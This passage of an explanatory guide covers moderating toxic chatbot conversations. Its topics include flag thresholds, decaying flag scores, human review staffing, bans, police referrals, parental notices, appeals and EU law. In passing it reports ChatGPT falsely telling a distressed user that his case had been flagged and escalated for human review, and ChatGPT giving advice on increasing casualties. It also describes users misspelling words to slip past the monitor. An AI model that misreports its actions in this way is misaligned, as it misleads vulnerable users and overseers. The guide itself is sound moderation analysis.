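To make a chatbot more cautious, the software can add an instruction for the rest of the conversation, such as avoiding insults even as a joke. It could also lower the monitor's threshold after a flag, but then a false flag makes another more likely. In the example service, moving from the high threshold to the low one raises the chance of another false flag in the next 20 harmless replies from 1% to 18%. An operator who lowers the threshold this way shouldn't count the extra flags toward a pause.

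Switching models makes most sense when the chatbot has turned hostile for no good reason. The new model might continue in the same tone, so the software should remove the toxic reply before passing the conversation on.

Rewriting a reply can fail repeatedly when the flag was wrong. If a novelist's villain triggers a false flag, the second draft will contain the same villain and probably trigger another. The software should stop after one or two attempts and send the reply to a better classifier. Replacing the reply with a refusal is harsher because the user gets no answer, so the operator should require more than a 4.8% chance of toxicity before doing it.

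### When the user is not at fault

A warning or a pause holds the user responsible for toxic text, while a rewrite only changes the text. A toxic reply from the chatbot is poor evidence that the user is at fault, because their message may have been harmless. If a user mentions their religion and the chatbot calls them vermin, a rule that counts toxic replies against the account would penalise them for the chatbot's insult.

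The software has to look at the user's message to find out whether they wanted the abuse. The message's toxicity score isn't enough, because a pasted-in hateful email will score high, while a polite request for "a message that will make my ex feel worthless" could score low. A guard model can instead judge whether the user asked for something the policy forbids. The table shows how this might work under the example service's policy.

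| The user's request | The chatbot's reply | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Help with French homework | Calls the user too stupid to learn | Rewrite it and log a chatbot failure |
| A translation of a hateful email | Translates it and says whose words they are | None |
| A joke about their own haircut | Insults their religion | Rewrite it and log a chatbot failure |
| A message to make an ex feel worthless, repeated after a refusal | A cruel message | Rewrite it, warn the user and count one flag |

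The user's next message also helps show whether they wanted the insult. Someone who didn't will usually object or change the subject, while someone who did may ask for a nastier one. Asking again after a refusal is stronger evidence of misuse than a single request, but it isn't proof. A novelist whose scene the chatbot wrongly refused will also rephrase the request.

The software also needs to treat abuse aimed at the chatbot separately from attempts to get the chatbot to write abuse about other people. An operator might decide that swearing at a chatbot after a bad answer deserves no penalty, since nobody else reads it.

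### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

Companies have put some automatic actions into operation and have only announced others.

| Trigger | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in ChatGPT | Usually a warning or a block | In operation |
| Attempts to find child sexual abuse material in ChatGPT | Warning, removal of the chat and a 24-hour pause | Released 16 November 2026 |
| Signs in ChatGPT that someone is fixating on violence | End of the chat, with a possible pause after several | Announced 30 October 2026 |
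| Persistent abuse of Claude | End of the conversation | Introduced August 2025 |

The ordinary warnings and blocks in ChatGPT cover the widest range of content, including toxicity. OpenAI applies similar checks to GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users build for others. If it finds a problem, it can block the GPT's distribution, and the builder can then edit the GPT to fix the problem. In describing these checks, OpenAI doesn't say how many flags lead to a warning or stronger action.

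The warnings about child abuse material are much stricter. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes them as a way to interrupt harmful behaviour and point people toward help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the warning explains the consequences, and specialist support stays available during the 24-hour pause. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

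A pause after one attempt is easier to justify for this material than for toxicity, because the material is illegal and few people ask for it innocently. If an operator applied the same rule to insults, one mistaken flag could lock out someone who was translating a message.

The October plan uses repetition instead. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT "will be able to automatically end the chat" if someone shows signs of fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If it ends multiple chats for that reason, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. If a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will also answer more conservatively when information could be misused. The plan therefore includes three of the actions in the first table, two of which depend on a record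 kept across chats.

OpenAI said the new safeguards would begin rolling out within a few weeks of 30 October, but gave no date for ending chats. It also didn't define a warning sign or say how many chats count as "multiple". An operator could likewise end a chat before pausing an account, but would have to set its own thresholds.

Claude itself decides when to end a conversation, without a separate score having to reach a threshold. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) says the company developed this ability mainly as part of its research into whether AI models might have welfare that matters. Claude is meant to use it only after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or if the user asks it to end the chat. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to provoke Claude into ending the chat, but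 it kept talking. One attempt is weak evidence of how often the feature works, but the result fits Anthropic's description of it as a last resort.

Anthropic also limits the harm from ending a conversation by mistake. The user can't send new messages in the ended conversation but can start another immediately. They can even edit an earlier message and continue from there, so someone who has spent weeks on a novel in one conversation doesn't lose it. This leniency makes the feature weak against a determined abuser, who can open a new chat.

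OpenAI plans to end chats in which a user fixates on harming another person, while Anthropic tells Claude not to end a conversation when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Ending the chat stops the chatbot from reinforcing the fixation, but continuing gives it a chance to calm the person down or direct them to help. The policies may conflict less than they appear to, since a person can be fixated on violence without being about to commit any. An operator monitoring toxicity will still face this choice, because people in crisis are sometimes abusive. Its software should check for signs of self-harm before it ends a chat or pauses an account over insults.

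Losing an account can do far more harm than losing a chat. *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (凤凰网科技, November 2026), a Chinese news report, described complaints from ChatGPT users whose accounts OpenAI had suddenly deactivated. Some said they had received no notice and could no longer open their chat histories and work files, and one had lost notes and diaries. OpenAI had given no general explanation. Nothing connects these cases to toxicity flags, but they show what users could lose if an operator paused their accounts by mistake. An operator could reduce the harm by letting people read and download their old chats during a pause.

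### Adding up flags

The simplest way to find repeated abuse is to set a threshold for flags in a fixed period, such as three in 30 days. Operators and users can both understand this rule, but a flag counts fully on day 30 and not at all on day 31. The rule also gives a mild insult the same weight as a death threat.

A points system can give more weight to severe abuse and gradually forget old flags. One version adds up

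$$S = \sum_i w_i\,2^{-d_i/h}$$

where $w_i$ is the severity weight of flag $i$, $d_i$ is the number of days since it happened, and $h$ is the half-life, the time it takes for a flag to lose half its value. Suppose an insult has a weight of 1, a threat has a weight of 3 and the half-life is 10 days. A user with one insult from 20 days ago, another from 10 days ago and a threat today has 0.25 + 0.5 + 3 = 3.75 points. If the service pauses accounts at 4 points, this user keeps access for now. Another insult tomorrow would take the total to about 4.5 and trigger a pause.

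Decay can miss slow, steady abuse. A user who sends one insult every 10 days has a total of 1 point, then 1.5, then 1.75, and never reaches 2, however long they continue. The rule of three flags in 30 days would catch them at the third insult. An operator who cares about such abuse could use a longer half-life or keep a simple count of flags alongside the points.

Severity weights can also penalize users heavily for false flags. Flags for threats are wrong more often than flags for insults, and in the earlier example fewer than 6% of them were correct. If each threat flag adds 3 points, most of those points will be for messages that weren't threats. The software should have a second classifier confirm a threat before adding any points for it.

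The operator also has to decide when to count several flags as one. If a user's message and the chatbot's reply are both flagged, that is one incident, and so is a user pressing "retry" three times on the same request. If the operator later finds that a classifier was making a particular mistake, it should remove the points that mistake produced. Otherwise, those points will still count against users after the classifier is fixed.

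### Three flags in 30 days

Suppose the example service pauses any account that gets three flagged replies in 30 days. A user receives 600 replies in that time. If all of them are harmless and the false positive rate is $F$, the user can expect $m = 600F$ mistaken flags. If mistakes fall at random, the chance of getting three or more is approximately

$$1 - e^{-m}\left(1 + m + \frac{m^2}{2}\right)$$

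The terms in the brackets account for zero, one and two flags. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, $m$ is 0.3 and the chance is 0.36%. If all 500,000 users were innocent, the service would pause about 1,800 of them each month. At a rate of 0.01%, $m$ is 0.06 and it would pause about 17. A fivefold drop in the error rate reduces wrongful pauses by a factor of about 100, because three mistakes have to happen to the same person.

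Whether 1,800 wrongly paused accounts are acceptable depends partly on how many abusive users the rule catches. Suppose 1,000 users seek out abuse and all of them reach three flags. At the higher error rate, only 36% of the paused accounts would belong to abusive users. At the lower rate, 98% would, which meets the 95% standard in the first table.

Wrongful pauses also add up. If 1,800 a month were spread randomly across users, about 21,000 users, or 4% of the total, would get at least one in a year.

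These figures include only harmless replies that the monitor flags by mistake. The rule pauses more innocent users if it also counts toxic replies they never asked for. The example service's chatbot writes 300,000 toxic replies a month, or 0.6 per user, and the high threshold flags 60% of them. If those replies go to users at random and every flag counts against the account, the expected number of flags per user rises from 0.3 to 0.66. The service would then pause about 14,700 innocent users a month instead of 1,800. Improving the classifier's recall would increase that number, because the monitor would flag more of the chatbot's toxic replies.

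The operator should therefore count only exchanges in which the user sought the abuse. The formula still applies, with $F$ as the share of innocent exchanges that the software wrongly counts against the user.

### When mistakes fall on the same users

A classifier that misclassifies a user's messages once is likely to do so again, because the user's subject matter and dialect tend to stay the same. Someone who writes crime fiction this week, for example, will probably write it next week. Three mistakes about the same user are therefore much more common than the formula predicts.

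Suppose 2% of users get half of all the mistaken flags, the other half fall evenly on everyone else, and the average false positive rate stays the same. The table shows how many innocent users the service would pause each month.

| Rule | Average false positive rate | Mistakes spread evenly | Half of mistakes fall on 2% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three flags | 0.05% | 1,800 | 10,100 |
| Three flags | 0.01% | 17 | 1,900 |
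| Five flags | 0.05% | 8 | 8,700 |

At the lower error rate, wrongful pauses rise from 17 to 1,900 when mistakes are clustered, about as many as the worse classifier causes when its mistakes are spread evenly. Requiring five flags instead of three hardly helps either. It protects users who are only occasionally flagged by mistake, but the 10,000 users in the affected group average 7.5 mistaken flags a month at the 0.05% rate, so most of them still reach five.

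Clustering doesn't always increase the number of people affected. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the service makes 150,000 mistaken flags a month. If all of them were for the same 500 users, the service could mistakenly pause only those 500. But it would pause them every month, and they could do little about it except stop using the chatbot for whatever the classifier misclassifies.

Counting at most one flag per conversation removes some of these mistakes. In the earlier role-play example, a harmless conversation with a villain produced 32 false flags on average, which this rule would reduce to one. The rule doesn't help a novelist who starts a new chat for each chapter, because each chat can be flagged separately.

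For those users, a larger model could read all the flagged exchanges together before the software pauses the account. Three scenes from the same novel, for example, look much less like abuse when read together than when scored separately. This would be cheap because few accounts get that far. At GPT-4's earlier price for short messages, reviewing three exchanges from each of even 10,100 accounts a month would cost about $42. Longer exchanges would cost more, and a larger model might share the first classifier's bias against a dialect, so the operator would still need to check its decisions for the affected groups.

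An operator can estimate the number of wrongful pauses before pausing anyone. It can apply the rule to several months of stored flags, list the accounts that would have lost access, and have people review a random sample. The stored flags already reflect any clustering on the service, so the operator doesn't have to guess how large it is.

### Whether warnings change behaviour

Operators often prefer warnings because they seem gentle and might prevent further abuse. Whether they prevent any on a chatbot is much less certain.

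*OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that OpenAI developed its warnings about child abuse material with child protection organisations and Joel Scanlan, a University of Tasmania researcher who independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. Neither that report nor the one from Newsroom America gives the trial's results. Reminding people of the legal consequences may stop them from looking for illegal images. Even if the trial clearly succeeded, the result might not apply to toxicity, because people face no legal consequences for insulting a chatbot.

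Anthropic calls Claude's ability to end conversations an ongoing experiment, but its announcement includes no data on whether users behave better in their next chat. Incidents at DoorDash dropped after the introduction of a whole moderation system, so the drop can't be credited to warnings.

An operator could test warnings on its own service by randomly warning half of the users who qualify and only logging the flag for the rest. Comparing the same users before and after a warning would be misleading, because people get warnings when they are behaving at their worst, and many would calm down anyway. If 10% of unwarned users send more abuse within a week and a warning reduces that to 8%, the operator would need about 3,200 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

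The operator shouldn't judge the result by the monitor's flags alone. Users who receive a warning learn that the monitor caught something, and some will respond by writing "h\*te" instead of changing their behaviour. Flags would then fall while abuse stayed the same. To find out whether abuse had fallen, people would have to read a random sample of later messages from both groups, without knowing who had received a warning.

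The test should also measure how warnings affect innocent users. Someone who gets a warning while drafting a reply to a hateful post might give up on the reply or avoid the subject in future. Counts of abuse wouldn't include that harm, but the operator could check whether wrongly warned users abandon their conversations more often than similar users who received no warning.

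## Human review, bans, police reports and appeals

Software can warn a user or pause an account on its own, but a person should read the conversation before the operator bans a user or reports them to the police, because the harm of a mistake is hard to undo. People read far more slowly than classifiers do, so the operator has to decide which flags reviewers see, in what order, and with how much of the conversation.

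### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles suspected violence in ChatGPT. Classifiers, blocklists and other tools flag possible violations in what users write and do. Trained reviewers then examine the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case or give it low priority, decide that the user broke the rules, or send it on for a closer look.

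Only a limited number of cases go on to investigators, who rate the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

A toxicity reviewer could work similarly, although most cases would end sooner. On the example service, a reviewer might dismiss a flag on a villain's speech, log an unprovoked insult as the chatbot's failure, or confirm that a user kept asking for cruel messages about an ex. The reviewer would call in a specialist if a threat seemed to concern a real person, if the user might harm themselves, or if the decision depended on a dialect the reviewer didn't know well.

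OpenAI doesn't explain how it orders the cases waiting for review. An operator should weigh the chance that a flag is right by the seriousness of the harm, rather than sort by the classifier's score alone, because the most certain cases are often not the most serious. Suppose an insult flag has a 55% chance of being right and a threat flag has a 6% chance. If the operator considers a real threat 30 times as serious as an insult, the threat gets a priority of 0.06 × 30 = 1.8 and the insult 0.55. The threat should be reviewed first even though it is probably a false alarm. A threat to hurt someone tonight should go ahead of both.

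### How much a reviewer reads

A reviewer reading at an ordinary 240 words a minute can read 480 words in two minutes, or about three exchanges if each has a 30-word message and a 120-word reply. That is enough to see that a user asked for a translation, but the reviewer could miss the start of a role-play or an insult that the chatbot built up to over an hour.

Reading all 20 exchanges of a longer conversation would take 12.5 minutes. The operator could instead show reviewers only the flagged reply, the user's request and the exchange before it, and let them open the rest. If reviewers needed the whole conversation in one case out of ten, the average review time would rise from two minutes to about three.

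Reviewers also need some protection from the monitor's influence. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.97 before reading a joke may be more inclined to call it abuse. The software could hide the score until the reviewer has decided, then show it only if it conflicts with the decision.

### Staffing the example service

At two minutes per flag, a reviewer who reads for six hours a day can review 180 flags. The table shows how many reviewers the example service would need to read every flagged reply.

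| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 108,900 | 10,995 |
| Reviewers needed each day | 605 | 61 |
| Toxic replies among a reviewer's 180 flags | 15 | 98 |
| Staff needed on five-day weeks | 847 | 86 |

The last row allows for weekends but not for holidays or illness. Flags on users' messages would increase these numbers, and so would having reviewers read whole conversations. At the high threshold, the service would need about 93 reviewers a day if one case in ten required the whole conversation, and about 382 if every case did.

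The low threshold would be a poor use of reviewers' time. It requires 544 more reviewers than the high threshold and catches 3,000 more toxic replies a day, or five or six per extra reviewer. Only 3.1% of the extra flags are correct, far below the 17% minimum for human review under the earlier cost formula.

A second classifier could make the low threshold more practical. Suppose it cut false and correct flags by the same proportions as Gligorić and colleagues' improved instructions did for GPT-4 on counterspeech and hate speech. The low threshold would then require 148 reviewers instead of 605 to handle about 26,700 flags a day, of which 8,730 would be correct. Ordinary replies differ from the examples in that test, so the operator would have to measure the actual reduction in workload.

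Most flags don't need a reviewer. If a flag only causes the chatbot to rewrite a reply, a reviewer who reads it an hour later can't help the user who waited for the new reply. The operator could have reviewers read a random sample of these flags and spend most of their time on cases that might affect an account or someone's safety.

This makes human review of serious decisions practical. In the earlier example of clustered mistakes, pausing accounts after three flags in 30 days affected 10,100 innocent users and 1,000 abusive ones each month. About 15 full-time reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of those 11,100 accounts.

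### What a backlog does to urgent cases

Suppose the example service has 55 reviewers on duty each day instead of 61. They can read 9,900 flags a day, which is 90% of what arrives. The other 1,095 join a queue, which grows to 32,850 flags after 30 days. If reviewers take flags in order of arrival, a new one then waits 3.3 days, even if it concerns a threat against a classmate.

Reading urgent cases first fixes this for the cases the software recognises as urgent. Even with 55 reviewers spread over four shifts, one becomes free about every nine seconds, so someone could open the case at the front of the queue almost immediately.

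But if new flags keep arriving faster than people can read them, nobody will ever read the lowest-ranked 10%. If 100 flags a day are urgent and the software puts five of them in that group, those five go unread each day. A message that calmly describes a plan to hurt a colleague, with no insults or swearing, could easily be one of them.

The operator should limit how long any flag can wait for review and have reviewers check a random sample from the bottom of the queue each day. If the sample contains urgent cases, the ranking is faulty, and hiring more people to read from the top won't fix it.

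### Reports from inside OpenAI

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to work through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. OpenAI's description, by contrast, could give the impression that a trained person promptly assesses every flag. One of the article's subjects, Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

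Both accounts could be accurate, since reviewers might assess each case carefully and still reach some of them too late. OpenAI's statement doesn't include the size of the team, the share of flags that people read or how long a flag usually waits for review. An outsider would need those figures to judge how well the process works.

A flag may also never lead to help for the user. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, examined over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who came to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Adler looked at the transcripts, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it said it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review and that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag. Adler lists both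 statements among ChatGPT's false promises.

The case involved delusions rather than abuse, but a chatbot that insults someone could make the same false promise. Operators should instruct their chatbots never to claim that a person will read a conversation, and to direct users to a reporting form that does reach a person.

### Who else reads the conversations

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents and real prompts which show that people other than safety reviewers also read ChatGPT conversations to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those chats contain sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that, under a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court, the duty to inform users falls on the company that collects the data.

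Users may accept that someone might read a death threat but not expect a contractor to read about their divorce. Operators can separate safety review from other reading of conversations by giving safety reviewers only flagged cases and barring the use of those cases for other purposes. OpenAI says its safety reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. An operator could go further by hiding names and contact details until a reviewer needs them, and by recording who opened each conversation.

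Governments can also obtain stored chats. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for user content and disclosed data for 62 of them. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, content requests rose to 146 in the first half of 2026, and emergency requests rose from 10 to 28. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and nothing connects them to toxicity flags. Still, a "threat" flag could look damning to an investigator who doesn't know that the classifier is usually wrong about threats.

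Deleting flagged chats quickly would reduce that risk, but users who appeal need the operator to have kept the evidence. The operator could keep confirmed cases until the appeal deadline and delete dismissed ones sooner.

### Account bans

OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately when it finds an offence that deserves a ban. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It has a zero-tolerance policy toward anyone using its tools to help commit violence.

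Abusive language usually takes longer to get an account closed than egregious violations do. In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI says it closed accounts for egregious violations, such as uploading child sexual abuse material, or for repeatedly uploading other prohibited content. Software counted each account's violations and sent warnings. People usually reviewed the individual violations that could lead to closure, and internal experts regularly checked the reviewers' work.

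A reviewer who reads the user's messages should usually notice when the chatbot produced the abuse unprompted, so that it doesn't count against the user.

A ban protects other people only if the banned user mainly harmed them through the chatbot. It can stop someone from mass-producing hateful posts, at least until they find another service. It doesn't stop someone who is planning to attack a person offline, and the operator can no longer monitor the plan.

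### The Tumbler Ridge case

In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people and injured at least 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

The attacker described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. About a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but OpenAI decided against it.

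OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral to the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

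O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its referral criteria, with advice from mental health and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

The attacker's use of ChatGPT went well beyond those few days in June. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a Mother Jones investigation found months of conversations about mass violence, including specific advice on how to increase casualties. Thirty new lawsuits over the attack had brought the number of consumer harm and wrongful death suits against OpenAI to more than 50 by early September 2026, Harrison Dupré reported that month.

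In June 2025, the monitor flagged the account and people read the messages, but the company did not call the police because the case did not meet its standard for doing so. A more accurate classifier would not have changed that decision. Better detection might have helped later, when the second account went unnoticed.

### From a few referrals to hundreds

OpenAI used to report few users, typically referring 15 to 30 cases a year, according to another Wall Street Journal report, from May 2026, summarised in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. Some staff wanted to refer more, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

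OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. A rate of 200 a quarter is at least 27 times the old rate based on the Journal's figures. The referrals still involved at most about one user in a million.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of those referrals were justified. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo notes that the company hasn't disclosed which agencies received them or how many led to arrests or charges.

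These referrals concern violence against other people. In September 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI's April 2026 statement also limits police referrals to cases where others are at risk of harm. OpenAI reports child abuse material separately, and sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026.

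### Why companies should report more

A person planning an attack may tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. If the company doesn't report the conversation, the police can't connect it with a recent gun purchase or a complaint from a frightened neighbour. The company only has to recognise that someone with more information and legal powers should look into it, even if it isn't sure that the user is dangerous.

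Waiting for a detailed plan before reporting a threat sets the standard too high, since people seldom give a name and a date when they describe an attack to a chatbot. Banning the user without telling anyone may be the worst option, because the danger remains and the company can no longer see it. Privacy isn't absolute in other confidential relationships either. In many US states, therapists may or must break confidentiality when a patient seriously threatens someone.

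The harms are also very unequal. A wrongly suspected user might have a frightening conversation with a police officer, while a missed attacker might kill several people. If failing to report an attacker is 100 times as bad as reporting an innocent person, the earlier cost formula supports a report whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1%.

The Canadian case is strong evidence that the old standard was too strict, since OpenAI has abandoned it. It is weaker evidence that a report would have saved lives, because nobody knows what the police would have found or done eight months before the attack.

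Rijo describes a case in Brazil in which a 36-year-old farmer allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the authorities arrested him. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved the boy's life.

### Why companies should report less

The farmer's lawyer denies that his client is guilty. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. The lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's answers. If a chatbot encourages dark talk, a user's messages can look much worse alone than in the full conversation, so an investigator who reads only those messages can't judge them fairly.

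Real attackers are so rare that even careful reviewers would report mostly innocent people. Suppose one in a million users of the example service plans an attack in a given year, and reviewers recognise 80% of attackers and wrongly report one in 100,000 other users. With 500,000 users on the service, reviewers would report an average of one attacker every two and a half years and five innocent people every year, so about 93% of the people they reported would be innocent.

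When OpenAI first announced police referrals in August 2025, readers who objected warned that armed officers often make a mental health crisis more dangerous. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai also asks how OpenAI would stop "swatters" from posing as someone else and typing violent threats to have the police raid that person's home.

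Referrals also affect people who never get reported. Someone with violent thoughts who fears the police may stop talking about them, including to a chatbot that could have directed them to help. A public defender quoted by Al-Sibai worries about criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes and need confidentiality. Once a company has built a system for reporting violence, governments may press it to report other things. False suspicions would probably fall mostly on people whom classifiers already misjudge, such as crime novelists and speakers of some dialects.

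There is some evidence that police contact can be dangerous. OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025) records the death of Alex Taylor, a man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who became attached to a persona that ChatGPT had created. He threatened OpenAI staff, and police later shot him dead during a violent episode. The case shows that such an encounter can be fatal, but no company referral led to his death, so it is not evidence of how often referrals would have that result. There is also no evidence on whether referrals discourage people from seeking help.

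### What the disagreement turns on

With the invented figures above, about 7.4% of the people reported would be planning an attack. That is well over the 1% needed to justify reporting if a missed attacker is 100 times as bad as a wrongful report. But a report helps only if the police can prevent the attack. If they prevent only one in ten of the attacks reported to them, the ratio falls from 100 to 10 and the required probability rises to 9.1%, so the same reports would do more harm than good.

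The decision therefore depends heavily on what happens after a referral, and companies have published almost nothing about that. OpenAI could learn a lot by asking the police, months later, which referrals involved a real danger and which led to an innocent person's arrest or injury.

An operator that monitors toxicity will rarely need to consider a police report, because an insult is no reason to call the police, however vile it is. A threat against a real person is different. The Tumbler Ridge case is a good reason not to require a stated target, method and date before sending such a threat to a specialist. Real attackers are rare, so an operator should never report anyone to the police based only on a score or one hurried reading. Any report should include the chatbot's replies and enough of the conversation to show whether the threat was part of a story.

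### Notices to parents

OpenAI also contacts parents in some cases. Since late 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's, though they can't read the conversations. If OpenAI's software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress, the parent may get a message with only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would also notify parents with linked accounts when it removes a teenager for breaking its rules on violence, according to *OpenAI Will Start Notifying Parents If Their Teen Has Been Kicked Off* (Moon, 2026).

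These notices don't always arrive when they should. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of such failures. A notice can go out only if the family has linked its accounts, the software has detected the danger and a reviewer has reached the case in time, so the lack of a notice doesn't mean that a teenager is safe.

A mistaken notice to parents can hurt a teenager in ways that a mistaken rewrite can't. Several classifiers give higher toxicity scores to harmless sentences about gay people, so a notice that described the flagged chat could reveal a teenager's sexuality to hostile parents. Some teenagers also talk to a chatbot about abuse at home, and a notice could reveal this to the abuser. Operators that notify parents about toxicity should limit notices to serious threats, have a person check each one first, and leave out the text of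 the conversation.

In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon add a similar feature for adults, letting them name a trusted contact for the company to notify if they might need support. Because the user chooses the contact in advance, this avoids some of the privacy problems of notifying a parent or the police.

### Notice and appeal

Users can challenge a decision only if they know about it. A useful notice identifies the message at issue, the rule it broke, how long the penalty lasts and how to appeal. "You violated our policies" doesn't give an innocent person enough information to contest the decision. The ChatGPT users in the Chinese news report who received no notice at all were even worse off.

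OpenAI generally lets people appeal when it closes their accounts, and its EU report for 2024 says a person reviews those appeals. That description doesn't include how many appeals succeed. Even a published success rate would be easy to misread, as the example service shows.

Suppose a rule that pauses accounts after three flags in 30 days pauses 1,800 innocent users and 1,000 abusive ones in a month. Half of the innocent users and 10% of the abusive ones appeal. The reviewer accepts 90% of the innocent users' appeals and 5% of the abusive users' appeals.

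| | Innocent users | Abusive users | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts paused | 1,800 | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| Appeals | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Successful appeals | 810 | 5 | 815 |
| Accounts still paused | 990 | 995 | 1,985 |

Appeal outcomes are a poor measure of how many pauses are wrongful. The true share is 64%. The appeal success rate, about 82%, overstates it, and successful appeals as a share of all pauses, 29%, understate it. If the reviewer simply approved the original decisions, the success rate could fall to almost zero while just as many pauses were wrongful.

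An operator can get a better estimate by re-reviewing a random sample of cases in which the user didn't appeal. The second reviewer shouldn't know what the first one decided. Handling 1,000 appeals a month, at 15 minutes each, would keep only about two reviewers busy.

People may also report a chatbot's harmful reply, and the operator should answer those reports too. In CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*, researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin submitted 20 reports through OpenAI's European reporting form, and 19 received no response. The sample is small, and the reports concerned subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, but a failure rate that high is unlikely to be due to chance.

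### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on how online services handle illegal and prohibited content, gives some users a right to explanations and appeals. The duties it imposes depend on the type of service. A hosting service stores information that users provide and ask it to store. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public at users' request.

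| Duty | Applies to | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reports (Article 16) | Hosting services | Confirm receipt of a report of illegal content and tell the sender what it decided |
| Give reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services | Tell the user the facts, the rule, whether automated tools were involved and how to challenge the decision |
| Report threats to life (Article 18) | Hosting services | Promptly tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety |
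| Hear complaints (Article 20) | Online platforms | Offer a free appeal for at least six months, and not leave the decision to software alone |
| Allow outside review (Article 21) | Online platforms | Let users take the dispute to a certified body, whose decisions aren't binding |

Small companies are generally exempt from the last two duties.

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and its definitions don't fit chatbots neatly. A service that saves a user's messages and uploads looks like a hosting service, at least for that material. If so, an operator that bans someone in the EU over abusive messages has to give reasons. But Article 20's right to a free appeal probably doesn't cover that ban, because a private conversation doesn't reach the public. It more plausibly covers the removal of a customised chatbot from a public store. OpenAI's report under the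 Act includes closed ChatGPT accounts as well as its public GPTs, search tool and forums, but that doesn't settle what the law requires.

The same doubt affects police reports. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) says chatbots have no clear legal obligation to report planned violence. But if a chatbot counts as a hosting service, Article 18 already requires such reports in the EU, and its standard may be stricter than OpenAI's own. The duty applies when the company learns of information that raises a suspicion that a life-threatening crime is likely, even if the crime is not imminent.

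The law gives even less protection to a user whose chatbot keeps rewriting a harmless scene. Article 17 covers restrictions on information that the user provided, which probably excludes the chatbot's own replies. An operator that wants these users to be able to object has to add its own button for objections.

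## Checking that the monitor still works

Appeals and objections reveal a monitor's mistakes only when users notice and contest them. Nobody reviews most of the example service's 10 million daily replies, so the operator doesn't know which are toxic and has to estimate precision and recall from samples that people label. It has to keep doing this because a monitor that worked at launch can get worse without any visible fault.

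### Sampling for precision and recall

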